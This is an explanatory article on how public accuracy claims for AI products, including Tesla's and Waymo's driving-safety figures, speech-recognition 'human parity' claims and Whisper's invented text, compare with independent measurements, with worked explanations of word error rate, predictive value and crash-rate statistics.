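# How AI companies' public accuracy claims have held up against independent measurement

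## What an accuracy claim states and how outsiders can check it

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) products often publish figures for how often a product is right or how safe it is. Most of these accuracy claims compare the product with people, such as speech-recognition software with professional transcribers, medical software with doctors, or self-driving software with ordinary drivers. The company usually chooses the test, runs it and announces the result. In an independent measurement, the company does not control the data, the method or the publication, and the result does not always match the one the company announced.

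For much of 2025, Tesla executives said that a car running Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that steers and brakes while a human driver supervises, is ten times safer than a human driver. A former federal statistician recalculated the figure for Reuters (2026), counting the same kind of crash for both FSD and human drivers, and got about three times safer. Other flaws made even that figure doubtful. Waymo, whose robotaxis run with nobody in the driver's seat, similarly claims that its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than people driving the same distance in the same cities. This claim held up much better. Using its own definition of a crash, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the company's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers.

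### The parts of a claim

"Safer than a human driver" leaves out nearly everything a checker needs. A complete claim has seven parts:

- the task, meaning what exactly the product does;
- the test data, meaning the recordings, scans or miles behind the figure;
- the metric, the quantity that the testers compute;
- the reference standard, whatever they take as the right answer, such as a checked transcript or a biopsy result;
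- the human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same task;
- the conditions of use;
- the product version.

In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) give a similar list for products already in use. They advise evaluators to specify the claim first and then work out what evidence would support it. They consider starting from whatever data are already available a recurring mistake.

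An advertisement rarely specifies more than one or two of the seven. Changing any of the others can change the accuracy figure, even if the slogan stays the same.

The choice of human baseline can change a safety multiple more than threefold. According to Tesla figures reported in Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026), US drivers overall had one major collision every 660,000 miles. People driving Teslas manually had one every 855,000 miles without the cars' active safety features and one every 2.2 million miles with them. A car that went 6.6 million miles between major collisions would be ten times safer than the average US driver but three times safer than a person driving a Tesla with those features on. Tesla describes the comparison within its own fleet as the most direct one, though its best-known multiples use the national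 average.

Conditions of use matter about as much. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of Phoenix where its cars drive, and 6.71 in the corresponding parts of San Francisco. A fleet with two injury crashes per million miles would have slightly more than human drivers in Phoenix and 70% fewer than human drivers in San Francisco. For this reason, Waymo advises against using a national average.

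A small change in the metric can also change the reported result a lot. Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is 82% if airbag deployments in any vehicle count, and 95% if only those in the robotaxi count.

For crashes, the reference standard depends on what counts as a crash. In *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS result, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the accounts of 736 incidents that operators of driverless vehicles had reported to the government. They judged that a reasonable person might have called the police about 22% of them. In medicine, the reference standard is often either a biopsy or the opinion of other doctors. A cancer detector that makes the same mistakes as radiologists will look excellent when checked against radiologists' opinions, but less accurate when checked against biopsies.

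Accuracy claims with the same wording can describe different tasks. Waymo's software drives alone, while Tesla's FSD drives with a person ready to take over. Tesla's figures therefore compare human drivers with human drivers assisted by software, as ten traffic-safety researchers pointed out to Reuters. Speech recognition has the same problem with test data, since a company may test on people reading aloud in a quiet room while its customers record meetings.

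Waymo's published crash rates pool every software and hardware release to date, because splitting the miles by release would leave too few crashes in each group to analyse. This choice is defensible and common in vehicle-safety research, but it means the headline rate describes an average of past releases, weighted towards recent ones, rather than the software on the road today.

### The measures

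Speech recognition has a standard metric, the word error rate (WER). A scoring program lines up the software's output with a reference transcript, counts the substituted words (S), the deleted words (D) and the inserted words (I), and divides the total by the number of words in the reference (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose the speaker says the ten words "the patient did not take the blue pills on Monday" and the software writes "the patient did take the blue bills on a Monday". It has dropped "not", put "bills" for "pills" and added "a", so the WER is (1 + 1 + 1) / 10, or 30%. Each error adds ten percentage points, even though the missing "not" reverses the meaning and the extra "a" is harmless. Someone also has to decide before scoring whether "10" matches "ten" and whether "um" counts as a word, and two companies that quote a WER may have decided differently.

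A test for a disease can miss people who have it or flag people who don't, so describing its accuracy takes at least two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears. A patient who tests positive needs a third number to know how likely they are to have the disease. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease, and it falls as the disease gets rarer.

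Take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity and give it to 1,000 people. If 500 of them are ill, the test flags 450 of the ill and 50 of the healthy, so 90% of flagged people are ill. If only 20 are ill, or 2%, it flags 18 of the ill and 98 of the 980 healthy. Now 18 of 116 flagged people are ill, about 16%. In general, with p as the share of tested people who are ill:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

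The product is the same in both cases. A company that tested it on a sample in which half the people were ill could truthfully advertise that nine in ten of its alarms are right, but a screening clinic that bought it would see more than five false alarms for every true one. "Accuracy" in the plain sense, the share of all answers that are correct, can mislead too. It is 90% in both groups, but in the second group a program that cleared everybody would score 98% while missing every sick patient.

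The basic measure for cars is the crash rate, the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven. The miles are the exposure, meaning the amount of use over which failures are counted. A crash count alone is a poor measure of driving quality, since a fleet that doubles its miles will roughly double its crashes even if it drives just as well.

Crash rates are easy to compare incorrectly. In 2022 US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. As Waymo explains, that makes 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi operator counts its own crashed vehicles, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Comparing it with 1.9 makes the fleet look about three-quarters worse than it is. Miles per crash, the inverse of the crash rate, is also easy to misread. An increase of 250,000 miles per crash halves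 the number of crashes over a given distance if the starting figure is 250,000, but removes only a quarter of them if it is 750,000.

Serious crashes are rare, so luck affects any count of them. A confidence interval is a range of true rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. The procedure for the usual 95% interval would capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated measurements. At one stage Waymo had 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million miles. The standard method for counts gives an interval of roughly 0.33 to 0.67. The human rate for the same kind of crash was 1.65, far above that range, so luck is a poor explanation for the gap.

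A collision-free record over a short distance proves much less. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence for European regulators, lists more than 793,000 miles of test driving without a collision attributable to FSD's performance. At the US average that Tesla uses, one major collision every 660,000 miles, drivers would average 1.2 major collisions over that distance, and about 30% of them would have none.

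Confidence intervals account only for chance. With billions of miles of data, the interval can be very narrow even when the comparison is between two different kinds of crash.

### Degrees of independence

A measurement's independence depends on who paid for it, who supplied the data and who could have stopped its publication. If a company can hold back results it dislikes, the published ones will tend to favor it even when each is reported honestly.

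Companies' claims about driving safety vary in how far outsiders can check them. Tesla publishes headline figures, seeks no peer review and keeps its crash data secret, according to Reuters. Waymo's staff write its main safety studies but publish them in peer-reviewed journals. Peer reviewers judge whether a method is sound but do not normally collect the data again. Waymo also posts its mileage and the identifiers of its crashes so that others can repeat the calculations. Swiss Re, an insurance group, led a further study of insurance claims in collaboration with Waymo.

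The IIHS, a research body funded by US car insurers, is further removed from Waymo. Its researchers took human drivers' crashes from state police records and robotaxi crashes from reports that companies must file with the federal government. But the robotaxi mileage came from Waymo, because companies don't have to report it. If Waymo had overstated its miles by a fifth, its crash rate would come out a sixth too low, and nobody outside the company could easily tell. Waymo's safety page also quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading of research partners. None of this is a sign of bias, but describing the study only as "independent" would leave it out.

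Lin and colleagues describe a tension between access and independence, because a system's operator usually holds the best records of how much people used it and what went wrong, but also has the most to gain from a good result. Excluding the operator would make many rigorous evaluations impossible. They recommend openness about definitions and data, replication by others, and controlled access for auditors. The United States requires little of this for cars. A letter from Senator Markey's office (2026) to the federal road-safety agency noted that the agency does not require manufacturers to submit their public safety statistics for independent verification.

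### The kinds of check

Outsiders have gone about checking claims in five main ways, which answer different questions.

| Kind of check | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running the same test | Whether the published score comes out again, and whether the scoring was fair to both product and people | How the product does on other material |
| Testing on new data (in medicine, external validation: data from places or people that played no part in building the product) | Whether the accuracy carries over to recordings or patients the company did not choose | What happens once people act on the output |
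| Following the product in use | Whether it works with real staff, equipment and patients | How much of the result is due to the software, unless the researchers assign its use at random |
| Analysing crash records | How often rare, serious failures occur over millions of miles | A rate, if nobody discloses the exposure |
| Demanding the company's own evidence | What the company knew when it made the claim | How accurate the product is, if the company never tested it properly |

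An accuracy claim can pass one check and fail another without anyone having lied. If outsiders reproduce the published score on the original test but get a lower score on new recordings, the company reported its test correctly, but the test was a poor guide to the product's ordinary use.

Crash records need the most caution of the five, because regulators collect them mostly to spot defects, not to rank companies. Lin and colleagues use California's reports on test vehicles as their example. For years, companies told the state how often their self-driving software disengaged during testing and how far the vehicles had driven. But each company chose its own streets, vehicles and testing strategy, so a low count could reflect good software or quiet roads. The state's motor-vehicle department describes the reports as records of individual companies' activity, not as a comparison between them.

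Auditing takes months, so a journalist or academic who can do only one audit will tend to choose a claim that already looks wrong. Reuters examined Tesla's statistics after the company's chief executive had promised full autonomy every year for a decade, and the Reuters investigation led to the senators' letter. This selection probably makes famous cases worse than accuracy claims in general. Missing data may have the opposite effect, because a company with a poor record has less reason to release its data. The IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, since the other robotaxi companies in its sample had not released usable mileage. Neither effect has been measured, so the share of famous claims that failed is not an estimate of how often accuracy claims fail in general.

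## Speech recognition: the human parity claims re-measured on the same test

In October 2016 Microsoft announced software, now long obsolete, that "recognizes the words in a conversation as well as a person does". "We've reached human parity," said Xuedong Huang, the company's chief speech scientist. The press repeated the claim in its broadest form, under headlines such as The Next Web's *Microsoft’s speech recognition is now just as accurate as humans* (2016) and SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft says its speech recognition AI is a match for any human* (2016). The evidence came from a test that other laboratories already used, and several of them checked the claim over the next six years. Much of the argument was about how well people transcribe phone calls when they don't know they are being tested.

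### Microsoft's measurement

The test is a set of recorded phone calls that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used in 2000 to compare speech-recognition systems. One half, Switchboard, has 20 calls between strangers discussing an assigned topic. The other half, CallHome, has 20 calls between friends or relatives talking about whatever they like. Each half contains a little over 21,000 words.

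Researchers had long put human error on this kind of speech at 4%. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, traced that figure to a "personal communication" and decided to measure human error themselves. Microsoft already sent recordings every week to a large transcription company, where one person typed a transcript from scratch and a second listened and corrected it. One week the researchers added the NIST calls to that week's recordings without comment. The transcribers received the same short clips as the software, each with only one side of the call.

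The company's transcripts had a word error rate (WER) of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome. Microsoft's software scored 5.9% and 11.1%, which its researchers later revised to 5.8% and 11.0%.

These leads were tiny. The 0.1-percentage-point lead on Switchboard is about 21 words, and the final 0.3-point lead on CallHome is about 65. In the original paper, the software's Switchboard lead was even smaller, about a dozen errors out of more than 1,200. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017), by two members of the team, found no statistically significant difference between the software and the transcribers. Error rates also varied so much between speakers that a different set of forty could easily have moved either Switchboard score by most of a point. "Parity" was a fair word for this result, but the parity paper's statement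 that the system "edges past the human benchmark" was generous.

The choice of transcribers mattered far more than a few dozen words. Xiong and colleagues themselves cited error rates of 4.1% to 4.5% for extremely careful transcription of a similar NIST test from 2003, and 9.6% for quick transcription. The figures come from *Transcription Methods for Consistency, Volume and Efficiency* (Glenn, Strassel and colleagues, 2010). They measure how often transcribers disagreed with each other, on different calls from those used for the 5.9% figure, so they are not strictly comparable with it. But they suggest that a careful person might make fewer errors than both the transcription company and the software.

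### IBM's measurement

IBM had a competing system and doubted the 5.9%. In March 2017, *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues) reported a second measurement of human error on the same calls. IBM used Appen, its preferred transcription supplier, which assigned three transcribers and a senior colleague to check their work. All four were native speakers of US English with good records on earlier projects, and all learned the conventions behind the test's reference transcripts. The transcribers spent 12 to 14 hours on each hour of audio, listening to it three or four times, and the checker spent up to two more hours.

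| WER (%) | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcription company, after its second pass | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| Appen transcriber 1, before and after checking | 6.1, then 5.6 | 8.7, then 7.8 |
| Appen transcriber 2, before and after checking | 5.3, then 5.1 | 6.9, then 6.8 |
| Appen transcriber 3, before and after checking | 5.7, then 5.2 | 8.0, then 7.6 |
| Microsoft's software, 2016 (later figures) | 5.8 | 11.0 |
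| IBM's software, 2017 | 5.5 | 10.3 |

IBM used its most accurate transcriber, whose work had been checked, as the human baseline. That transcriber's error rate was 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's software had an error rate of 5.5% on Switchboard, or about 86 more errors than the transcriber, and 10.3% on CallHome, or about 760 more errors, an increase of roughly 50%. Saon and colleagues concluded that parity was attainable on Switchboard but "a distant dream" on CallHome. IBM had an interest in disputing a rival's claim of parity, but its figures also showed its own software making more errors than people.

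Choosing the best of three transcribers by their score on the test itself understates human error. The three checked transcripts have an average error rate of 5.3% on Switchboard and 7.4% on CallHome. Using the average matters somewhat on Switchboard, where IBM's software beat one of the three transcribers even after checking. It doesn't change the result on CallHome, because even the weakest transcriber's unchecked transcript had fewer errors than either company's software.

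Both companies' procedures included a second listener, so checking alone doesn't explain why the human baselines differ. Appen's second listener removed at most about a tenth of a transcriber's errors. Another difference, according to Stolcke and Droppo, is that Appen knew about the experiment and took an active part, whereas Microsoft's supplier thought it was doing an ordinary week's work. They also pointed out that Appen's transcribers knew the reference conventions, such as how to write half-finished words, which can improve a score even if the transcribers don't hear the speech any better.

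The most important difference on CallHome was probably context. According to Stolcke and Droppo, IBM's transcribers could listen to the entire conversation. This helps a listener get used to a voice and follow relatives who mention people and events without explaining them. Microsoft's supplier heard isolated clips. It missed the word "I" 73 times on CallHome and "and" 59 times, while IBM's best transcriber missed them 20 and 18 times. Omissions made up more than half of the supplier's CallHome errors, and Saon and colleagues attributed the gap between the two human baselines to these omissions.

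The right baseline depends on the question. A business that wants to replace its transcription service needs to know how accurate the service is on an ordinary day. Microsoft measured this, and Xiong and colleagues described their figures as the error rate of a professional doing "industry-standard" work. To judge whether software can recognise speech as well as people can, the better comparison is the error rate from careful transcription. More transcribers, or transcribers who could confer, would presumably make even fewer errors, as Stolcke and Droppo noted.

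### Microsoft's second claim

In August 2017 Microsoft announced that its software had reached an error rate of 5.1%, the same as IBM's best transcriber, and called this the "human parity" rate from the more careful study. The improved system also gained some of the context that IBM's transcribers had, because it used everything both speakers had said so far in the call to predict the next word.

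The 5.1% error rate was for Switchboard only. The announcement does not mention CallHome, and *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) left testing on it to future work. Microsoft had published CallHome scores for both people and software less than a year earlier. Its latest software error rate on CallHome, 11.0%, was 4.2 points, or about 900 words, worse than the 6.8% human rate from the same careful baseline it had just adopted for Switchboard. The new system would presumably have done better, but a 12% relative improvement like the one on Switchboard would have lowered the CallHome error rate only to about 9.7%.

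The technical report also gives a 7.2% error rate for the same system on the Switchboard recordings the team used for tuning, which came from a 2002 NIST test. This doesn't contradict the parity claim, because there is no matching human score for those recordings, but it suggests that the 5.1% score came from an easy set of calls.

### Faults in the test

Saon and colleagues reported that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test also appear in the recordings that laboratories used to train their systems, some of them in as many as eight conversations. Speech software is good at memorising how a particular person talks, so they thought this overlap made its scores deceptively good.

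Stolcke and Droppo looked for this effect in Microsoft's 2016 results. The software did worse on the four speakers who were not in its training data, with an average error rate of 7.5% against 5.9% for the others. But the human transcribers, who had not trained on anyone's voice, also did worse on those four, with 7.7% against 6.0%, so the four were apparently harder to understand. This makes a large effect unlikely, but four speakers are too few to exclude an effect of half a percentage point, which would be enough to change whether people or software did better on Switchboard.

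IBM also tried its software on four sets of phone calls that laboratories had not used for testing in more than a decade. Its error rates ranged from 7.1% to 8.3%, compared with 5.5% on Switchboard. The software had an error rate of 8.0% on the 2003 test, one of the four sets, where very careful transcribers had differed by 4.1% to 4.5%. Saon and colleagues considered the average across all their test sets, about 8%, a more realistic figure for their system.

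Scoring conventions could change error rates by as much as the differences in dispute. Some reference transcripts have "T. V." where others have "T V". When IBM's researchers deleted the full stops, the error rate on one of the older test sets fell from 8.0% to 7.1%, although the software had recognised no extra words. This drop was more than twice the gap between IBM's software and its best transcriber on Switchboard.

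The reference transcripts also contain mistakes. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022), Faria, Janin and colleagues hired a professional linguist to recheck the Switchboard references. The linguist could consult transcripts from four paid human services but none produced by software. Most of the corrections concerned contractions. A script supplied with the test had changed every "I'm" to "I am", whatever the speaker said, and the scoring software then often counted one right or wrong word as two.

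Faria and colleagues, who worked at a speech-technology company, re-scored several systems, including an IBM research system with a published error rate of 4.3%. With the original files, its error rate was 4.63%. Newer rules for matching equivalent spellings lowered this to 4.39%, and the corrected references cut it by more than a third, to 2.72%. Further changes, such as no longer counting "uh" and "uh-huh", reduced it to 2.30%. The year before, Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury had described their own latest result as "practically reaching the limit of the benchmark" in *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (2021).

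On the corrected test, the most accurate of the paid human services had an error rate of 4.33%, so by 2022 a research system was well ahead of commercial transcribers on Switchboard. The system had an advantage because it received the calls already cut into utterances, unlike customers' recordings, and because its developers, as they acknowledged, had tuned it on the test itself. Faria and colleagues corrected only the Switchboard half of the test.

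### Errors at equal error rates

Two transcripts with the same WER can contain quite different mistakes. Microsoft's original 2016 figures break down as follows.

| Errors per 100 words | Software, Switchboard | People, Switchboard | Software, CallHome | People, CallHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong word | 3.3 | 2.6 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| Missing word | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Added word | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
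| All errors | 5.9 | 5.9 | 11.1 | 11.3 |

On CallHome, the software left out about 700 fewer words than the transcribers but got about 500 more wrong. Xiong and colleagues suggested that professionals may prefer to skip a word they are unsure of, or may be in a hurry. Software developers tune their systems for the lowest total WER, which counts a wrong word the same as a missing one.

Stolcke and Droppo emphasised the similarities between people and software. Both made errors on the same short words, such as "I", "it" and "and", and mostly had trouble with the same speakers. The one clear exception was that the software often wrote "uh-huh" when the speaker had said "uh". It did this 45 times on CallHome, against 5 for the transcribers. People rarely confuse the two, perhaps because speakers use "uh" to ask the other person to wait and "uh-huh" to ask them to go on.

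At a speech-processing conference, Stolcke and Droppo also showed attendees pairs of flawed transcripts, one human and one from the software, with the correct text alongside. The attendees identified the human transcript in 188 of 353 attempts (53%), which is not significantly better than guessing. But they saw only one utterance at a time, and a tendency to omit words is much easier to detect over a whole call.

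In *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription* (2021), Mansfield, Ng and colleagues sorted the same errors by type of word and found larger differences. The software was 80% more likely than the transcribers to get a content word, such as a noun or a verb, wrong on CallHome, and about three times as likely to add one that nobody had said. The words the transcribers added were typically ones like "a" and "the" that made a sentence more grammatical, while the software's additions included rarer words, as when it turned "jazzercise" into "jazz exercise". The transcribers missed more than 13% of the "uh"s, "uh-huh"s and similar conversational words on CallHome.

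These differences probably make the human transcript better for a reader. A reader loses nothing when an "uh-huh" is missing, but a wrong noun can leave a sentence that still makes sense, so the reader has no reason to check the recording. The results of Faria and colleagues are consistent with this. Two of their paid human services had error rates of about 12% and 13%, partly because of how the scoring handled transcripts without speaker labels. Yet about 97% of the words those services wrote were correct, the same as for the two better human services and slightly more than for any of the commercial software.

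Omissions can be harmful, however. IBM's best transcriber left out "not" 13 times on CallHome, though some of these may come from how the scoring splits words like "don't". None of these studies tested what readers understood from the transcripts.

Software that talks to people may need a lower WER than a human transcriber to converse as well as a person. Mansfield and colleagues noted that listeners use words like "uh" and "uh-huh" to follow a conversation and take turns, even if they omit these words when transcribing. A dialogue system has to recognise such words before it can use them.

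### The narrow claim and the broad one

The narrow claim that Microsoft's software matched a commercial transcription service on this test held up. Mansfield and colleagues, from the University of Washington, re-scored the original transcripts, which Microsoft supplied, with their own published rules for cleaning up the text. The US National Science Foundation paid for part of the work. The team could not reproduce the earlier error rates, because Microsoft's researchers had not described their own clean-up in enough detail. But the comparison came out much the same, with error rates of 6.9% for the software and 7.0% for people on Switchboard, and 12.9% and 14.0% on CallHome. Two of the team's three statistical tests found no significant difference, and the third favoured the software.

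Microsoft's 2016 system made more errors than careful transcribers on both halves of the test, Switchboard and CallHome. Its successor matched them on Switchboard ten months later, but matching them on CallHome took longer. In 2021, a system that Tüske and colleagues trained on 300 hours of Switchboard calls beat the careful transcribers on Switchboard with an error rate of 5.0%, but its error rate on CallHome was still 10.0%.

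The broad claim that software recognised conversation as well as a person was wrong in 2016. Microsoft explained parity in its announcement as the error rate to expect from "a person hearing the same conversation", but the transcribers behind its human baseline had heard only clips. IBM's transcribers, who could hear the whole conversation, made between 21% and 38% fewer errors on CallHome than Microsoft's software did. The test also did not cover conversation in general. Its speakers were native speakers of English, and Mansfield and colleagues described recordings of this kind as free of noise and unrepresentative of the current US population. Microsoft said "as well as a person does" in the first sentence of its announcement, and further down listed background noise and the variety of ages and accents as unfinished work.

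## Speech recognition: products tested on recordings the vendor did not choose

Microsoft's parity scores came from a research system that its developers had prepared for one well-known test, but customers buy a general service and send it whatever recordings they have. In *WER we are and WER we think we are* (2020), Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues tested three commercial services on 50 real call-centre conversations, which two professionals had transcribed, and on the same Switchboard and CallHome phone calls that Microsoft and IBM had used.

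| WER (%) | Switchboard | CallHome | Call-centre calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.6 | 17.7 | 17.9 |
| Service 2 | 11.5 | 18.6 | 19.2 |
| Service 3 | 10.2 | 15.9 | 16.5 |
| Best published research results | about 5 | about 9 | – |

On Switchboard, the products made about twice as many errors as the best research systems of the time. Szymański and colleagues suggest two causes. First, the services had to find the speech in five-minute stretches of audio, while research systems usually get audio already cut into utterances. Second, research teams train the part of the software that predicts likely words on conversations like the ones in the test. A commercial service has to handle every kind of conversation, so its predictions fit any single test less well.

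The study did not test the two causes separately, but later work shows how large the effect of the first can be. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (Beck, Beranek and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve downloadable models on recordings split in several ways. OpenAI's Whisper Large v3 had a WER of 10.7% when people had marked the utterances and 42.9% when the audio was split automatically every 30 seconds. Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR 1.7B scored about 8% either way.

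The three services' error rates were only 0.2 to 0.7 points higher on the real calls than on CallHome. Unlike Switchboard, CallHome, which Microsoft left out of its second parity announcement, was therefore a good guide to accuracy on these customers' calls. Error rates were 14% to 17% for one group of insurance calls but 21% to 22% for travel bookings, where callers mention more dates, places and product names.

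Outsiders cannot repeat the call-centre test because legal constraints kept its authors from naming the vendors or releasing the recordings. The authors also gave no human error rate for the same calls. Nearly all of them worked at Avaya, which sells call-centre technology.

### Differences between speakers

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues named the companies they tested, and they published their data. They ran services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 black and 42 white Americans. Linguists had collected the interviews for other purposes, and human experts had transcribed them. The team took 2,141 clips from each group, averaging 17 seconds, and matched the two sets by clip length and by the speakers' age and gender.

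The average word error rate (WER) was 35% for black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's service did best overall, with 27% and 15%, and Apple's did worst, with 45% and 23%. The gap was wider for very poor transcripts. The WER was above 50%, a level at which a transcript may be useless, for 23% of the black speakers' clips and 1.6% of the white speakers'.

Two parts of a speech recogniser could have caused this. The language model predicts which words are likely to come next, so it could make errors on unfamiliar vocabulary or grammar. The acoustic model matches sounds to words, so it could make errors on unfamiliar pronunciation.

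The team first tested whether language explained the gap between the groups. Missing vocabulary explained almost none of it, because between 98% and 99% of the words each group used appeared somewhere in each service's output. The companies keep their language models secret, so the team used three public ones instead and measured how well they predicted each transcript. These models did badly on some features of African American English, such as "he a pastor" for "he's a pastor", but overall they predicted the black speakers' words better than the white speakers', probably because the black speakers used fewer different words.

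For the acoustic test, the team found 206 matched short phrases, such as "and my mother was a", that black and white speakers of the same gender and similar age had both said. Because the words were identical, any difference in WER had to come from the sound. Microsoft's WER was 13% for black speakers and 7% for white speakers, and Apple's was 28% and 12%.

Region and recording quality could also have contributed to the gap. All the white speakers lived in California and all the black speakers in the eastern United States, and the interviews from one town, Princeville in North Carolina, were on cassette tape. Princeville had the highest median error rate, 38%, but the digital recordings from Washington, DC, also had a high median, 31%, compared with 15% and 18% at the two Californian sites. In Rochester, New York, where the black speakers used few features of the dialect, the median was 20%.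 This pattern fits dialect much better than tape quality or region.

Google announced a word error rate of 4.9% in 2017, according to Built In. On the short matched phrases, its service had an error rate of 11% for white speakers and 17% for black speakers. The announced figure may well have been right for the recordings it was based on, but it was a poor guide to the product's accuracy on interviews.

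The gap seems to have narrowed since the 2020 audit. In the role-played calls that Beck and colleagues recorded, the twelve models had an average WER of 10.1% for speakers of African American English and 7.1% for speakers of general American English. But these are different systems from the five in the audit, and only one of the ten African American speakers was a man. The speakers' sex matters because the audit found a WER of 41% for black men and 30% for black women.

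### Text that nobody spoke

OpenAI released Whisper in 2022 and described its accuracy in English as "very close to human-level". The evidence came from *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), in which OpenAI compared Whisper with five professional transcription services on 25 recordings, including broadcasts, phone calls and meetings. The four services that relied on people alone did better than Whisper by a fraction of a percentage point, and the fifth, whose transcribers had software to help them, did better by 1.15 points.

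OpenAI chose these recordings and ran the test itself. In the same paper, OpenAI reports a WER for Whisper of 13.8% on Switchboard and 17.6% on CallHome. The scoring rules differ from Microsoft's, but these rates are well above the 5.9% and 11.3% that Microsoft had measured for the transcription company it used.

Whisper also sometimes transcribed a clip correctly and then added text that nobody had spoken, a fault that an average error rate does not reveal. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, measured how often this happened by running 13,140 short clips through OpenAI's online service twice, in April and May 2023. The clips came from interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. Because invented text usually changed between runs, a program picked out clips whose two transcripts differed by several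 words and ran longer than the speech, and people then checked them.

The researchers confirmed invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4%. Some of these clips had invented text in only one of the two runs, so the share of transcripts affected was slightly lower, at 1.2% (312 of about 26,300). They judged 38% of these transcripts harmful because the invented text described violence, included made-up names, relationships or illnesses, or imitated an authority such as a newsreader. The true rate was probably higher, since the method missed any invented text that was the same in both runs.

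In one clip, the speaker says in 17 words that someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat. Whisper transcribed all 17 words correctly, then added 16 more about a "blood-soaked stroller". The word error rate (WER) for that clip is 94%, but companies report WER over a whole collection of recordings. The clips in this study averaged about 14 words, so if 1.2% of transcripts each gained 16 words, the overall WER would rise by only about 1.3 points. A minor error, such as writing "a" for "the", would raise it by the same amount if it occurred once in every 75 words.

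WER cannot be calculated for a recording with no speech, because the formula divides by the number of words spoken. Researchers instead count how often the software produces any text. In a 2025 experiment by Barański and colleagues, described in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), Whisper Large v3 produced text for 40.3% of such clips. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found a rate of 86.9% for the same model on another set of clips, and reduced it to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal signals. The rate evidently depends a great deal on which sounds the testers choose.

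Pauses in ordinary speech had a weaker effect. People with aphasia pause more, and 1.7% of their clips led to inventions, compared with 1.2% for the control group. But within each group, the clips with inventions contained only slightly more silence than the rest. The statistical model in the 2024 study implies that going from the control group's level of silence (15% of a clip) to the aphasia group's (41%) increases the odds of an invention by just over a quarter.

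OpenAI appears to have fixed much of the problem in its online service. When Koenecke and colleagues re-ran the 187 clips in December 2023, only 12 produced invented text. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, because about two-thirds of those clips had produced invented text in both earlier runs. But older copies remain in use, since anyone can download the model. Fortune (2024) reported that people had downloaded one version more than 4.2 million times in a month, and that Oracle and Microsoft offered Whisper on their cloud platforms.

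Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI invented nothing comparable on the 187 clips, which led the researchers to call the problem specific to OpenAI. The comparison was tilted against Whisper, because it used only clips on which Whisper had already failed, and the other services may have failed on different ones. By 2026 the fault was clearly more widespread. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reported that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25% of files that contained only noise, and that Funasr-ASR did so for 29%. The paper's team chose the files and was presenting its own system, which wrote text for 4.5% of them.

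Koenecke and colleagues found that, apart from the invented text, Whisper's transcripts were often highly accurate, which is consistent with OpenAI's claim about average accuracy. But a person who transcribes a sentence correctly does not normally add another about something else, so describing Whisper as "close to human-level" was misleading about the kind of mistake users should expect.

### Newer systems on harder recordings

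Tests from 2025 and 2026 cover much of what Microsoft listed as unfinished work in 2016. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) compared 40 systems on accents, emotional speech, background sound and conversation. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2026) tested eight services on 732 utterances from eight speakers with dysarthria, a motor disorder that makes speech slurred or imprecise. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (McGuire, 2025) and *Beyond WER* (Husain, Pandey and Singh, 2026) looked at non-native or regional English.

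| Test | Systems | Source of the reference transcripts | WER in an easy and a hard condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alsayegh and Masood | Eight commercial services | Supplied with a public collection | Best service: 0.9% for mild impairment, 51.8% for severe |
| Beck and colleagues | Twelve downloadable models, no paid services | People working without software | Best model: 4.7% for Australian English, 11.1% for Scottish |
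| Ayllon and colleagues | 40 systems, both paid and downloadable | Software drafts that at least three people corrected | Best of the top ten: 2.6% over music, 12.5% over noise |
| Husain and colleagues | AssemblyAI's paid service and several downloadable models | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro; a person checked 750 | AssemblyAI: 7.2% for speakers from India, 13.0% for Latin America |
| McGuire | Five widely available systems | Supplied with a public collection | Best system: 5.4% for reading aloud, 6.3% for telling a story |

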